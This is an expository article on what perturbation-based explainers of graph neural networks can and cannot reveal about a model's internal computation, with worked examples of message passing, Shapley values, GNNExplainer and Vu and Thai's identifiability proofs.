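# What perturbation-based explainers of graph neural networks can and cannot reveal about a model's internal computation

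## How a graph neural network computes, and what explaining it can mean

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. A graph consists of nodes, which represent objects, and edges, which link pairs of nodes. The nodes can be atoms linked by chemical bonds, people linked by friendships, or roads linked by their connections. The network predicts something about one node, such as the traffic speed on a road half an hour from now, or about the whole graph, such as the energy of a molecule. Like other neural networks, it has many weights, which are numbers that are adjusted during training and mean little to a human reader.

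Researchers have therefore built explainers, which take a trained network and one of its predictions and report which parts of the graph mattered. Many explainers change the input, by altering the data attached to nodes or deleting edges, and observe how the output responds, without looking inside the network. These perturbation-based explainers are convenient because they work on any model you can run. It is much less obvious whether they can also reveal how the network arrived at its prediction. The answer depends on what the network computes between input and output.

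### Passing messages along edges

Two tables of numbers describe the input. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per node, and the row holds that node's features: the type of an atom, say, or the recent speeds on a road. For three nodes in a line, 3–2–1, the adjacency matrix is

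$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The zeros in the top right and bottom left corners record that nodes 1 and 3 have no direct link.

Most GNNs process these tables by message passing. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues noticed that at least eight earlier models were variations on this procedure, and gave it its common form in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017). The notation below follows *Limitations of Perturbation-based Explanation Methods for Temporal Graph Neural Networks* (Vu and Thai, 2023), the central work on what perturbation cannot reveal.

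Each node $i$ carries a state $h_i$, a list of numbers that starts out as the node's features. A layer of the network updates all the states at once, in three steps:

$$m_{ji}^{(l)} = \mathrm{MSG}\big(h_j^{(l-1)}, h_i^{(l-1)}\big)$$

$$a_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{AGG}\big(\{m_{ji}^{(l)} : j \in N_i\}\big)$$

$$h_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{UPD}\big(a_i^{(l)}, h_i^{(l-1)}\big)$$

First, every neighbour $j$ of node $i$ sends it a message $m_{ji}$, which the function MSG computes from the states of sender and receiver. Next, AGG combines the incoming messages into one quantity $a_i$. The set $N_i$ of neighbours has no natural order, so AGG is usually an operation that ignores order, such as a sum, a mean or a maximum. Finally, UPD computes the node's new state from $a_i$ and its old state. The superscript $l$ counts layers. After the last layer, $L$, the function READOUT computes the prediction for a node from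 its final state, or for a whole molecule from the final states of all its atoms. The trainable weights are in MSG, UPD and READOUT.

In a small example, the graph is the path 3–2–1 and each node has a single feature, with value 1 for node 1, 2 for node 2 and 5 for node 3. The message is the sender's state, AGG sums the messages, and UPD adds that sum to the node's own state. A trained network would also multiply by weights and apply a nonlinear function, but this example omits both to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

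| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| After layer 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 + 1 + 5 = 8 | 5 + 2 = 7 |
| After layer 2 | 3 + 8 = 11 | 8 + 3 + 7 = 18 | 7 + 8 = 15 |

If READOUT returns the final state, the prediction at node 1 is 11. After the first layer, node 1 holds 3, which does not depend on node 3 because node 3 is two edges away. But node 2 now holds 8, which includes the 5 from node 3, and it passes this total to node 1 in the second layer. Raising node 3's feature from 5 to 6 therefore raises the prediction to 12. With only one layer, the prediction would not have changed. In general, a node can receive information from as many edges away as the network has layers.

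For arbitrary features $x_1, x_2, x_3$, the same steps give $2x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3$ at node 1. Each coefficient is the number of walks from that feature's node to node 1. A walk is a sequence of nodes along which information travels from an input to the prediction. It lists the starting node and then one node per layer, so a two-layer walk has three nodes. Node 3 has one walk, 3→2→1. Node 2 has two, because its value can move to node 1 in the first layer and stay there (2→1→1), or stay at node 2 in the first layer and move in the second (2→2→1). Node 1 also has two, 1→1→1 and 1→2→1.

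*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Mishne and colleagues, 2025) draws the network's computation graph with a separate copy of the nodes for every layer and arrows from each layer to the next. The input edge between nodes 1 and 2 can appear several times in this graph, once for each layer in which it carries information. Deleting the edge from the input removes all of its copies.

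### Adding a memory

Traffic, payments and the weather unfold over time, and temporal GNNs exist for such data. A temporal GNN reads a sequence of inputs $X^{(1)}, X^{(2)}, \ldots$ and carries a memory $H$ from each time step to the next. Vu and Thai write this as

$$H^{(t)} = \bar\Phi\big(H^{(t-1)}, X^{(t)}, A\big)$$

where $\bar\Phi$ is an ordinary GNN with its several layers. The first step has no earlier memory to draw on. Time steps and layers are separate counts: within one time step, messages pass through all the layers.

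Suppose node 1 in the small example stores the largest value it has computed so far. At the first time step the features are 1, 2 and 5, and the stored value becomes 11. At the second, node 3 has dropped to 3 and the two layers compute only 9, so the model still returns 11. Changing node 3 from 3 to 4 raises the layers' result to 10, which is still below 11, so the prediction stays the same. It depends on node 3's earlier value of 5, which is no longer in the current input.

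A working model of this kind is Zhao, Song and colleagues (2018), in *T-GCN*, who forecast traffic on road networks, among them one from taxi speeds in a district of Shenzhen. In their graph the roads are the nodes, and an edge means that two roads connect. At each time step a two-layer GNN combines the speeds on neighbouring roads. A gated recurrent unit, a standard component for sequences, then blends the result with the stored state:

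$$h_t = u_t \ast h_{t-1} + (1 - u_t) \ast c_t$$

Here $c_t$ is a candidate state, which the unit computes from the current traffic and part of the old state, and the gate $u_t$ lies between 0 and 1. A gate of 0.9 keeps nine tenths of the old state. In Zhao and colleagues' equations, the old state enters after message passing, so each road's old state is used only to update that road's state. In Vu and Thai's more general form, the old state enters at the first layer along with the features, so messages can also carry it along edges.

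T-GCN reads snapshots of the whole graph taken at regular intervals, while other temporal GNNs read a stream of separate events. *GRExplainer* (2025) starts from this distinction and presents a method for explaining both kinds of model. *Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies event-based models in which every node has its own memory vector. The model rewrites a node's vector whenever the node takes part in an event, such as a payment between two accounts.

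### Two questions under one word

Someone who asks "Why did the model predict 11?" may want to know which inputs the output depends on, and how, or what internal steps the model took to produce it. Since the words "explanation" and "because" apply to both, it is easy to mistake an answer to the first question for an answer to the second.

Two short programs show the difference between what an output depends on and how it is computed. Both add three whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$. One adds $a$ and $b$ and then adds $c$ to the result; the other adds $b$ and $c$ and then adds $a$. Given 2, 3 and 5, both return 10. A tester who can run the programs but not see their code can establish that raising any input by one raises the total by one, whatever the other two inputs are. This fully describes how the output depends on the inputs, but no number of runs can show the tester which program is which.

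The programs still differ internally. Halfway through, the first holds a 5 and the second an 8. If we overwrite that intermediate value with zero, the first program returns 5 and the second returns 2. The order of addition is therefore a real fact about each program and matters to anyone who modifies it, but it can't be inferred from the totals.

The restriction to whole numbers is needed because a tester could use decimal fractions to tell the programs apart by their rounding. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The internal difference stays hidden only if the outputs agree exactly on every input the tester is allowed to try. Two models that agree on every input are functionally equivalent, whatever they do inside.

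Cognitive scientists have other names for this distinction. *Re: Pylyshyn: Against Imagery*, an archived e-mail discussion of the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, uses "weak equivalence" for a match in inputs and outputs and "strong equivalence" for a match in the program itself. In machine learning, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates behavioural interpretability, which studies a model's input-output pairs, from mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations in between. It classes methods that score the importance of inputs as behavioural, because they identify which inputs matter but not the computation that links them to the output.

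Two neural networks can compute in different ways and still be indistinguishable from their outputs. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds two small networks of noisy units, one with feedback loops and the other a one-way chain. For every input, their outputs after a fixed delay have the same probabilities, so one cannot tell them apart by setting the input and reading the output at that delay, however many trials one runs. Recording a single interior unit identifies the network with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

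That pair is tiny and was built for the purpose, but ordinary training also leaves a good deal of freedom in how a network works internally. The same paper shows this with 30 recurrent networks trained on one task. All 30 reached perfect accuracy, but they differed in how many internal units carried the answer. Equal accuracy on a task is a weaker condition than functional equivalence, so this result does not establish that the 30 networks are indistinguishable by their outputs.

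The small GNN raises the same difficulty. The formula $2x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3$ fully describes how the output depends on the inputs while the edges stay fixed. But someone who had only the formula could not tell whether the coefficient 2 on $x_2$ comes from two walks that each carry the value once or from one walk that doubles it.

### Where perturbation fits among the explainers

Surveys such as *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) sort the methods that explain single predictions into four families. Gradient-based methods use derivatives to compute how steeply the output changes with each input. Decomposition methods divide the output score backwards, layer by layer, among the inputs, and some assign the shares to whole walks through the graph. Surrogate methods fit a simpler, readable model to the network's responses to many variants of one input. Perturbation-based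 methods, of which GNNExplainer is the best known, look for the parts of the graph whose retention or removal most affects the output. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023) adds the distinction that matters most here, which is that gradient and decomposition methods need access to the network's internals and surrogate methods do not. The families overlap, and Kakkad and colleagues class GraphSVX and PGM-Explainer as surrogates, while Vu and Thai count both as perturbation-based. The label makes little difference to the limits of such methods, because an explainer that receives only altered inputs and the resulting outputs cannot extract more information than those pairs contain.

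### What a user might want to know

Vu and Thai ask whether there are facts about a model's internal behaviour that a given kind of perturbation cannot reveal. Their practical motive, given in the first version of their paper, *On the Limit of Explaining Black-box Temporal Graph Neural Networks* (2022), is to identify what people should not infer from an explanation.

The roads an explainer highlights may not show the route information takes inside the network. Suppose a traffic model forecasts a slowdown on road 1, and an explainer highlights roads 2 and 3. Because road 2 lies between roads 3 and 1 on the map, a traffic engineer might conclude that the model passed information about congestion on road 3 through road 2. The explainer may not have tested that route. If a second model gives the same responses but sends the information another way, the highlighted map fits both models equally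 well.

Liu and colleagues point out that earlier explainers for event-based temporal networks hold the final memory fixed while they test everything else. In fraud detection, for example, such an explainer can show that a recent payment mattered, but not how older payments affected the prediction by shaping that memory.

Many users don't need to know how a model works internally. A customer whose payment a bank has blocked mostly wants to know which transactions in the input led to the block. An engineer who wants to repair the model does need to understand its internals, as does anyone who must vouch for its behaviour on untested inputs. Barez and colleagues argue that guarantees about untested inputs require mechanistic analysis, though they also describe it as resource-intensive and often incomplete. A less demanding method that needed no access to the internals would be very useful if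 it could do the same job. How well it could do so depends on whether it can change node features, edges, or both.

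## What a perturbation-based explainer measures

A perturbation-based explainer repeatedly selects which parts of the input to keep, builds the altered graph, runs the trained network on it and records the output. It then uses these records to score nodes, edges or features. In *GraphSVX*, Duval and Malliaros (2021) describe six explainers, including their own, as versions of this procedure. The six differ mainly in how they choose what to keep, build the altered graph and turn outputs into an explanation.

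The explainer represents what to keep as a mask, a list with one number for each part under test, where 1 means keep and 0 means remove. To remove an edge, the explainer sets its entry in the adjacency matrix to 0. Removing a node is harder to define, because the network requires features for every node and no feature value means "nothing here". PGM-Explainer leaves the edges alone and replaces the node's features with their averages over all nodes, while GraphSVX cuts the node's edges. In a traffic network, a road with average speed still sends its neighbours a message, but a road without edges sends none, so the two methods can produce different outputs.

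### Four outputs and their summaries

Suppose a target node has two neighbours, $a$ and $b$, and the explainer may delete the edge to either or both. The network $f$ responds as follows.

| Edges kept | Neither | $a$ only | $b$ only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Suppose a network receives a message of 1 from each of two neighbours, adds the messages and squares the total. It outputs 4 with both edges present, 1 with only the first, 1 with only the second, and 0 with neither. As long as the features stay fixed, deleting edges can produce only these four outputs, so every score that an explainer reports about the two edges summarises them.

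There are several reasonable summaries. Adding $a$ to the bare target raises the output by 1, while deleting $a$ from the full graph lowers it by 3. (Researchers call the second measurement occlusion.) The two differ because the effect of $a$ depends on whether $b$ is there, and the size of that dependence is the interaction:

$$f(ab) - f(a) - f(b) + f(\varnothing) = 4 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 2$$

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, gives each edge a single number by averaging over the orders in which the edges could arrive. If $a$ comes first it adds 1, and if it comes second it adds 3, so its Shapley value is 2. The same holds for $b$, and the two values add up to the full output of 4. For a set $N$ of $n$ parts, the value of part $j$ is

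$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(f(S \cup \{j\}) - f(S)\big)$$

The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing a total among parts that satisfies all four of these conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable parts get equal shares, a part that never changes the output gets a share of zero, and the shares for a sum of two functions are the sums of the shares for each function.

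The Shapley value loses information despite these properties. A network with the outputs 0, 2, 2 and 4 also gives each edge a value of 2, although its edges don't interact. Someone who sees only the Shapley values cannot tell this network from the one in the table.

The number of runs also grows quickly. Twenty edges have more than a million subsets, so GraphSVX samples masks and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. It scores the target's own features and all the other nodes, replacing each masked feature with its average over the dataset. If a sampled mask keeps a node three edges away but none of the nodes in between, that node is cut off from the target and its influence would appear to be zero. GraphSVX therefore restores one shortest path between them. When two paths are equally short, GraphSVX chooses which one to restore, so the score is not evidence of which one the network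 relies on. Another Shapley-based explainer, SubgraphX, scores whole subgraphs. It uses a tree search to find the important ones, as *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) describes.

In *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue that many explainers miss joint effects because they perturb edges one at a time. Their example is the nitro group in a molecule, whose bonds, they say, contribute more together than the sum of their separate contributions. But that comparison depends on how the separate contributions are measured. In the four-output example, the pair of edges contributes 4, while the separate contributions sum to 2 if each edge is added alone and to 6 if each is deleted from the full graph. Chen and colleagues score by deletion. Under deletion, a pair's contribution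 exceeds the sum of its members' contributions only if the interaction is negative, which happens when one edge can substitute for the other. They propose dividing the graph into clusters and deleting whole clusters, which is useful whether the interaction is positive or negative because it provides outputs that can't be obtained by deleting single edges.

### Keeping the prediction or flipping it

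Many networks output a label, such as "toxic" or "not toxic", and the user wants to know what the label depends on. Suppose the network in the example answers "yes" when its output is at least 3. The two edges together are then sufficient for a "yes", and each is necessary, since deleting either one flips the answer. If the threshold is 1 instead, the four outputs stay the same, but either edge is sufficient alone and neither is necessary.

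Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *GNNX-BENCH*, define two search problems of this kind. A factual explanation is the smallest subgraph on which the network $\Phi$ makes the same prediction as on the whole graph $G$. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change that produces a different prediction:

$$G^* = \arg\min_{G' :\, \Phi(G') \neq \Phi(G)} \mathrm{dist}(G, G')$$

The distance is usually the number of edges changed. With the threshold at 3, the solution is to delete any one edge, and with the threshold at 1, it is to delete both. CF-GNNExplainer searches for such a change with a mask and a loss function that rewards flipping the label and staying close to the original graph. CLEAR trains a generative network to propose altered graphs. Kosan and colleagues found that counterfactual explainers often break the rules of the domain, for instance by turning a molecule into an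 invalid one, which can make the results hard to use in practice.

GNNExplainer, which Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, introduced as the first general explainer for these networks, looks for a small subgraph that keeps the prediction. Its objective is to maximise the mutual information between the predicted label $Y$ and the subgraph $G_S$ with its features $X_S$:

$$\max_{G_S}\; H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S,\, X = X_S)$$

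Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is constant for a trained network, so the task is to find a subgraph that leaves the network as certain as possible. Since there are far too many subgraphs to try, GNNExplainer gives every edge $e$ a weight $\omega_e$ between 0 and 1, which makes it a soft mask, and multiplies the adjacency matrix by these weights. Common implementations then minimise

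$$-\log P_\Phi\big(y \mid A \odot \omega,\, X\big) + \alpha \sum_e \omega_e + \beta\, H(\omega)$$

The first term is small when the model still gives the original label $y$ a high probability on the masked graph. The second penalises large explanations. The third is an entropy penalty that is highest for weights of one half, so it pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. Gradient descent adjusts the weights, and a final cut-off discards the low ones. GNNExplainer can learn a mask over features in the same way.

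The mathematical justification for replacing many possible subgraphs with one weighted graph assumes that the objective is convex. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks violate this assumption, but defend the method by pointing to the quality of the explanations it found in experiments.

*On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) observes that this objective captures sufficiency. The objective does not test what happens when the highlighted part is removed and the rest is kept. With the threshold at 1, the size penalty can lead GNNExplainer to keep $a$ and drop $b$. A reader might then conclude that $b$ is irrelevant, although $b$ alone would have given the same answer.

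If a network has no randomness, each run gives an exact result. Deleting $b$ lowers the output from 4 to 1, and more data could not overturn that. Claims about sufficiency, necessity and interaction are just as certain, provided the explainer has run every graph that the definition requires. If a search finds five deletions that together flip the label, then five are enough, but showing that this is the smallest explanation requires checking every smaller set.

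As with the two addition programs, the explainer does not show the steps between input and output. If $s$ is the sum of the messages, one network might compute $s^2$ and another $s + 2\max(0, s-1)$. Both return 0, 1 and 4 when $s$ is 0, 1 and 2, so they agree on every graph that edge deletion can produce.

### Which explainers use only inputs and outputs

Vu and Thai list seven explainers as black-box methods, which in the 2022 version of their paper means that the explainer has no access to hidden activations or gradients. Not all seven fit this description. The table compares five of them, based on the original papers for GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and GraphSVX and on Duval and Malliaros's account of the other two.

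| Explainer | What it changes | What it uses from the network |
|---|---|---|
| GraphSVX | Keeps or isolates nodes; keeps or averages the target's features | Outputs |
| PGM-Explainer | Keeps or averages the features of nodes | Outputs |
| GraphLIME | Nothing | Outputs for neighbouring nodes on the original graph |
| GNNExplainer | Edge weights between 0 and 1; features | Outputs and gradients with respect to the mask |
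| PGExplainer | Edge weights between 0 and 1 | Outputs, gradients and the nodes' final states |

GraphSVX and PGM-Explainer only perturb the input and observe the output. *Perturb More, Trap More* (Ji, Wang and Wu, 2020) introduces TraP2, which does the same. It adds and deletes edges at random, masks or rescales features, records the outputs and fits a simpler model to them. GraphLIME also needs no access to the network's internals, but it hardly counts as a perturbation method because it relates the features of nearby nodes to the predictions the network already makes for them.

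GNNExplainer is a borderline case. Software normally computes its gradients by working backwards through the network's layers, which requires access to the weights. But a gradient with respect to an edge weight is the limit of the change in output divided by the change in that weight, so a tester could approximate it from the network's outputs alone if the network accepts fractional edge weights. Vu and Thai's definition of edge perturbation excludes fractional weights because it only allows an explainer to set entries of the adjacency matrix to zero. A proof that covers deleting edges entirely therefore does not automatically cover GNNExplainer.

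PGExplainer departs further from the closed-box setting. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, train a second network that scores the edges for many predictions at once, so that it need not start afresh for each one. To explain the prediction at node $v$, it scores the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ by

$$\omega_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}\big([z_i;\, z_j;\, z_v]\big)$$

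where MLP is a small neural network and $z_i$ is the state of node $i$ after the last layer of the network under study. Because these states are internal, PGExplainer could give different explanations for two functionally equivalent networks. It still has no direct view of the earlier layers or of the messages that produced those states.

### Edges at half strength

A soft mask makes the search easier, but it creates graphs with no counterpart in the data. A chemical bond that is 25% present has no chemical meaning, but the network still returns an output for it. Any mask value other than 0 or 1 may add meaning or noise that was not in the original graph, which Yuan and colleagues call the "introduced evidence" problem.

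The two formulas $s^2$ and $s + 2\max(0, s-1)$ agree on all four real graphs. But when both edges have weight 0.25, $s$ is 0.5, and the first network returns 0.25 while the second returns 0.5. An explainer that uses such values to adjust its mask may treat the networks differently because of how they respond to graphs that never occur. PGExplainer reduces the problem by sampling weights close to 0 or 1, which Yuan and colleagues classify as an approximately discrete mask. GraphSVX avoids the problem for edges by either keeping or fully deleting each one.

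Gradient descent on a soft mask also limits what the final weights can mean. He and Mishne analysed GNNExplainer through edge gradients, the rates at which the output changes with the weight of each edge. In a network that answers "yes" or "no", with a probability of "yes" that rises with its output, the edge weight that best preserves a "yes" is 1 if increasing the weight raises the output everywhere between 0 and 1, and 0 if it lowers the output everywhere in that range, regardless of the gradient's size. For a network with a single linear layer, they proved that the optimal subgraph consists of exactly the edges that contribute positively.

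Their experiments tested how far this holds for the actual algorithm. In one, they trained a single-layer network to judge whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours, in graphs of 2,000 mostly grey nodes. They compared GNNExplainer's masks with a rule that keeps every edge whose gradient exceeds a small positive cut-off. The average cosine similarity was 0.998, where 1 means that the masks are proportional. For a four-layer network that predicts the distance to the nearest infected node, the similarity to the edges with positive gradients was 0.847.

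An edge to a blue neighbour, which counts against the answer "red", therefore gets the same weight of 0 as an edge to a grey neighbour, which has no effect. The user can recover the missing evidence by running GNNExplainer again with the opposite label as its target. When He and Mishne subtracted the second mask from the first, the result had a similarity of 0.974 to the raw edge gradients. In this simple case, two full optimisations gave roughly the same result as a single gradient computation.

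The proofs mostly concern linear networks and treat edges one at a time. They also assume that each edge's gradient keeps its sign as the edge's weight goes from 0 to 1. On real data, this held for most edges when the network classified nodes, but almost every edge gradient changed sign when it classified whole graphs. The proofs therefore don't cover whole-graph predictions, although GNNExplainer's masks still resembled the positive-gradient rule in those experiments. He and Mishne attribute the resemblance partly to the penalties that favour small, all-or-nothing masks.

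### Graphs unlike the training data

Deleting edges entirely avoids fractional edges, but it can still produce graphs unlike any in the network's training data. The output on such a graph is still a fact about the network, but it is difficult to use to explain the original prediction. If deleting a bond lowers a molecule's toxicity score, the bond may have carried evidence of toxicity, or the network may handle broken molecules badly.

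Soft masks make this worse, because the model was trained on edges that are either present or absent and is then tested on weighted ones. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) addresses this mismatch by training a surrogate network on weighted graphs sampled around a first explanation. *RAW-Explainer* (2025) applies a similar idea to knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities. It trains an auxiliary network on graphs with randomly deleted edges, deleting more of them further from the entities in the query because useful explanations tend to be local. But both networks are separate from the model that made the prediction, and where their outputs differ from that model's, the explanation may describe the added network instead.

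Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, locate part of the trouble in masking itself. Multiplying a message by a number below 1 removes information and also makes the message smaller, so a change in the output could come from either effect. They measure the scale of a layer by the average squared length of its messages. If edge $e$ carries a share $\eta_e$ of that scale and the mask multiplies its message by $\rho_e$, the layer keeps the fraction

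$$1 - \sum_e (1 - \rho_e^2)\,\eta_e$$

Halving a message that carries 30% of the scale leaves 77.5% of it. If the same loss occurred independently in three successive layers, about 47% would remain. Luo, Yin and colleagues call this compounding "scale drift". Masking does not always shrink messages. If a node receives the messages +1 and −1, they cancel, so deleting the −1 makes the node's next message larger. In the trained networks the researchers measured, however, masking did shrink the messages, and the gap between masked and unmasked messages persisted or widened in later layers.

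A badly chosen explanation could also cause a shift, so the researchers repeated the test with the benchmark's annotated ground-truth edges instead of a learned mask, and the shift remained. On a task that involves counting rings in molecules, masking degraded the target prediction by 0.57 on their normalised measure. When they instead replaced part of each message with a random vector of the same length, which keeps the average scale constant, the degradation fell to 0.02. Across that task and a related ring task, the replacement reduced the degradation by an average of 78.8% and the distance between the original and altered graph representations by an average of 70.9%.

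Random messages are not natural inputs either, so matching their length removes only one source of distortion. The method also overwrites messages inside every layer, so someone who can only submit graphs and read outputs cannot use it.

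## How to prove that an internal fact is out of reach

Testing an explainer on models whose workings you know can show that this explainer fails, but not that every possible explainer must. Proving that requires an argument about the information an explainer receives, regardless of how it uses that information.

### One pair of models is enough

An explainer's response set contains everything it may collect: all pairs of a permitted perturbed input and the output the model returns for it. Let $P(\Phi)$ be the response set of a model $\Phi$, and let $\theta(\Phi)$ be some fact about the model's interior, such as which neighbour passes information to the target node. This fact is identifiable within a class $\mathcal{M}$ of models if

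$$P(\Phi_1) = P(\Phi_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \theta(\Phi_1) = \theta(\Phi_2) \quad \text{for all } \Phi_1, \Phi_2 \in \mathcal{M}$$

If two models in the class have the same response set but differ in the fact, it is unidentifiable.

Statisticians and economists use the same definition, with the distribution of the data in place of the response set. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, stresses that identification, which concerns what we could learn from unlimited data of the kind we have, comes before estimation. The definition above likewise assumes that the explainer has the whole response set, although no real explainer could run that many tests.

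To prove that a fact is out of reach, it is then enough to find two models, $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$, that differ in the fact but have the same response set, $P(\Phi_1) = P(\Phi_2)$. An explainer is an algorithm $g$ that takes a response set and returns an answer, so it returns the same answer for both models, and that answer is wrong for at least one of them. More computing power doesn't help. Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't help either, because both models give the same output on the first test, which leads to the same second test, and so on. If $g$ guesses at random and is right about $\Phi_1$ with probability $p$, it is right about $\Phi_2$ with probability at most $1-p$, so for at least one of the models, its probability of being right is at most 1/2.

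*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example of such a pair. In both models, a hidden fair coin determines how each patient responds to a treatment.

| | Coin shows heads | Coin shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1, treated | survives | dies |
| Model 1, untreated | survives | dies |
| Model 2, treated | survives | dies |
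| Model 2, untreated | dies | survives |

Half the patients survive in every row, so a randomised trial of any size gives the same result under both models. If a patient received the treatment and died, the coin must have shown tails. Without the treatment, that patient would have died under model 1 but lived under model 2, and no trial can establish which is true. Logicians have long used the same technique, called Padoa's method, to prove that one concept cannot be defined in terms of others.

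If no such pair exists, the response set determines the fact. *Hypothesis Testing over Observable Regimes in Singular Models* (2026) applies the same criterion to statistical models: a function of the parameters represents something observable only if it takes the same value at any two parameter settings that produce the same distribution. Working out that value may still take an impractical amount of computation.

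### Vu and Thai's version

Vu and Thai apply this reasoning to three classes of explainer, which differ in what they may change.

| Class | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Node perturbation | Feature values, up to a bound $K$ | All edges |
| Edge perturbation | Which edges are deleted | All feature values, none above $K$ |
| Node-and-edge perturbation | Both, with features up to $K$ | Nothing |

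For node perturbation, for example, the response set is

$$P = \{(X, A, \Phi(X, A)) : X_i \le K\}$$

Vu and Thai need the bound because the models they construct behave as intended only while the features stay below a threshold set by the models' parameters. They defend it by arguing that $K$ can be arbitrarily large and that explainers often give little weight to inputs far from the original.

Proving that an explanation is wrong also requires knowing the right one. Vu and Thai call the set of all explanations an explainer might return the interpretable domain. It could consist of scores for nodes and edges, of linear functions, or of probabilistic graphs. The member of this set that correctly describes a model is its transparent model, $I(\Phi)$. A complicated network may have no faithful description in a simple format, so Vu and Thai make an Existence assumption, which they have to verify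 for each model they build. They follow earlier work that planted a linear function inside a closed box so that the correct explanation was known from the start.

An "Unidentifiable Proof" for a class $G$ of explainers then consists of two models that satisfy two conditions on a set $S$ of inputs:

$$g(\Phi_1(X)) = g(\Phi_2(X)) \quad \text{for every } g \in G \text{ and every } X \in S$$

$$I(\Phi_1(X)) \neq I(\Phi_2(X)) \quad \text{for some } X \in S$$

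Equal response sets guarantee the first condition, and one can check that the sets are equal by following the arithmetic of the two networks. The second condition needs the most care and is harder to check because it requires working out both transparent models.

### Is the correct explanation unique?

Vu and Thai choose Bayesian networks as their interpretable domain. A Bayesian network is a graph of arrows between variables, without cycles, that represents the independence relations among them. Once you know a variable's parents (the variables with arrows into it), its other non-descendants don't help you predict it any better. In the chain $a \to b \to c$, $a$ may help to predict $c$, but not once you know $b$. A dynamic Bayesian network has a copy of each variable for every time step, with arrows from one step to the next, so it suits models with a memory.

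In Vu and Thai's explanations, each node of the input graph gets one variable per time step. The variable for node $i$ stands for everything the node sends out at that step: its messages in every layer, its memory and its output. A network of these variables is the transparent model if every independence it implies holds for the messages and if it is minimal. Without minimality, a network with an arrow between every pair of variables would always qualify, because it implies no independence, but it would explain nothing.

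On a single input, every message is a fixed number, and a fixed number is independent of everything, so the minimal network would have no arrows. The definition therefore makes sense only if the inputs vary according to some distribution, which Vu and Thai do not specify, and their notation $I(\Phi(X))$ suggests one explanation per input. Drawing each feature independently at random from the numbers between 0 and $K$ can repair this.

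Uniqueness is more of a problem, because "the transparent model" presupposes that there is only one, and minimality doesn't ensure that. One reason is that arrows can often be reversed. The chains $a \to b \to c$ and $a \leftarrow b \leftarrow c$ express the same independence, and *The Impact of Variable Ordering on Bayesian Network Structure Learning* (2022) calls such networks Markov equivalent.

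"Minimal" can also mean two things. In the usual sense, a network is minimal if deleting any arrow would make it imply a false independence. Suppose nodes 2 and 3 each send node 1 an independent random 0 or 1, and node 1 outputs the sum. Two arrows, from 2 to 1 and from 3 to 1, describe this correctly. But if you build the network in the order 1, 2, 3, you need three arrows, because the two messages are dependent once you know the sum. This network is also minimal, since you can't delete any of the three. *Automated Construction of Sparse Bayesian Networks from Unstructured Probabilistic Models* (2013) describes the same problem, with a minimal network that connects every pair of variables and so represents no independence.

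Vu and Thai argue for minimality by counting arrows, which suggests they mean it in the stricter sense of having as few arrows as possible. That rules out the three-arrow network, but different networks can still tie for the fewest arrows. Suppose node 3 sends a random number to node 2, node 2 passes it on unchanged, and node 1 outputs it. The chain 3→2→1 is a correct description with two arrows. So is the network with arrows from 3 to 2 and from 3 to 1, because the numbers at nodes 2 and 3 are always equal and either one predicts the output perfectly. This second network has an arrow from node 3 to node 1, although the two aren't neighbours and no message passes directly between them.

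*Efficient Bayesian network structure learning via local Markov boundary search* (2021) explains that, for a fixed order of the variables, the minimal network is unique if every combination of values has a positive probability. Graph neural networks routinely copy and forward values, which violates this condition because a copy can never differ from its original. Fixing the order isn't straightforward either, because each of Vu and Thai's variables pools a node's messages from all layers. When two neighbours exchange messages, each one's later message depends on the other's earlier one, so neither variable clearly comes first.

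The tie occurs in Vu and Thai's first construction, where two nodes send the same two numbers in opposite order. Their second condition compares one minimal network per model. Their conclusion still holds if the condition is strengthened to require that no network be minimal for both models. A node that never sends anything has a constant variable, which has no arrows in any minimal network. In the first construction, the node that sends nothing in one model is active in the other, so the two models have no minimal network in common.

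### The same result without Bayesian networks

Vu and Thai point out that other kinds of explanation would also work, as long as they are informative and the correct one can be determined. The simplest is the set $\theta(\Phi)$ of neighbours that send the target node a non-zero message on at least one permitted input. If two models have equal response sets, but the target receives non-zero messages only from node 2 in one and only from node 4 in the other, then $\theta$ is unidentifiable. The proof requires no probability distribution or notion of minimality, and anyone can check it by tracing the messages, as Vu and Thai do in the appendix to their 2022 version.

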